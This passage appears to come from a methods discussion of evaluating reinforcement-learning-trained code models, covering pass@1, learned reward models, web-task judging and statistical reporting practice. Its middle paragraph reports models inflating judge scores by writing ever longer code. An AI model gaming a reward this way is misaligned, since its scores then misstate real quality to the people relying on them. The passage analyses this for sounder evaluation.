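Pass@1 measures functional correctness, which is only part of what people want from code. A function can pass every test and still be unreadable, or open to attack through an input that no test includes. A slow program may also pass if the test inputs are small. If the recorded preferences favor readable code, a policy that writes more readable programs should get a higher reward at the same pass@1. The reward model would then be measuring a useful quality that the tests don't measure.

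This changes how to interpret the low reward for the correct fraction program. The low reward was an error if the preferences were meant to record only correctness, but some penalty for dense code was reasonable if they were meant to record overall quality. The incorrect program's high reward is hard to defend either way, because readers of clear code still need it to work.

Tests can miss a lot in web pages, because code can run without errors and still produce a broken layout or a button that does nothing. The Qwen Team judged 671 web tasks with checklists that averaged about 26 items, and only 38% of the items concerned function. The rest covered content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. When the team trained models against judges that were given only code and screenshots, the models raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. This did not happen with a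 judge that operated the page in a browser. Measuring more than correctness can therefore bring back the weaknesses of learned reward, unless the judge also observes what the program does.

Correctness still matters most to many users. The same team analysed senior software engineers' feedback on a coding assistant and found that 57% of the negative comments concerned faulty execution and 21% misunderstood requests. A higher reward for style would not adequately make up for a drop in pass@1, but it might be a reasonable way to choose between two policies that solve equally many problems.

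### What papers should report

The easiest improvement is to publish the result for every problem. A 164-row file recording whether PPO-M and PF-PPO solved each problem would let readers run the paired test themselves. If the file included the programs, readers could also test them on HumanEval+ and see how much of the lead remains under better tests.

Sampling several programs per problem would make the comparison more precise. In an example where Miller assumes that success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across problems, taking four samples per problem halves the variance of a score, and taking more can reduce it by at most two thirds. The standard error should be calculated from each problem's average, because four attempts at one problem are not four independent problems. For HumanEval at 50% accuracy, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable gap is about 8 points with pairing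 alone and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. PF-PPO's lead is within that 2-to-4-point range.

Claims about methods require several training seeds, even though this takes more compute. If pass@1 has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points from seed variation alone. Five runs of each method would reduce it to about 1 point. Researchers should also choose the checkpoint on separate validation problems, or use the last one, and name the main comparison in advance. Otherwise, the best result from five epochs and eleven strategies will overstate how well that strategy performs.

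To show that similar reward hides different correctness, a paper also has to measure reward and correctness on the same programs and report the reward separately for correct and incorrect programs on each prompt. It should give the KL divergence from the SFT model at each checkpoint. PF-PPO trains on fewer responses than PPO-M, and the KL divergence would show whether PF-PPO reached a similar reward while staying closer to the SFT model.

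Finally, the comparison needs a benchmark that was not used to choose the method or the checkpoint, preferably one whose problems were published after the models' training data was collected. By Wang's rule of thumb, it should have well over a thousand problems if the expected gain is only two or three points.
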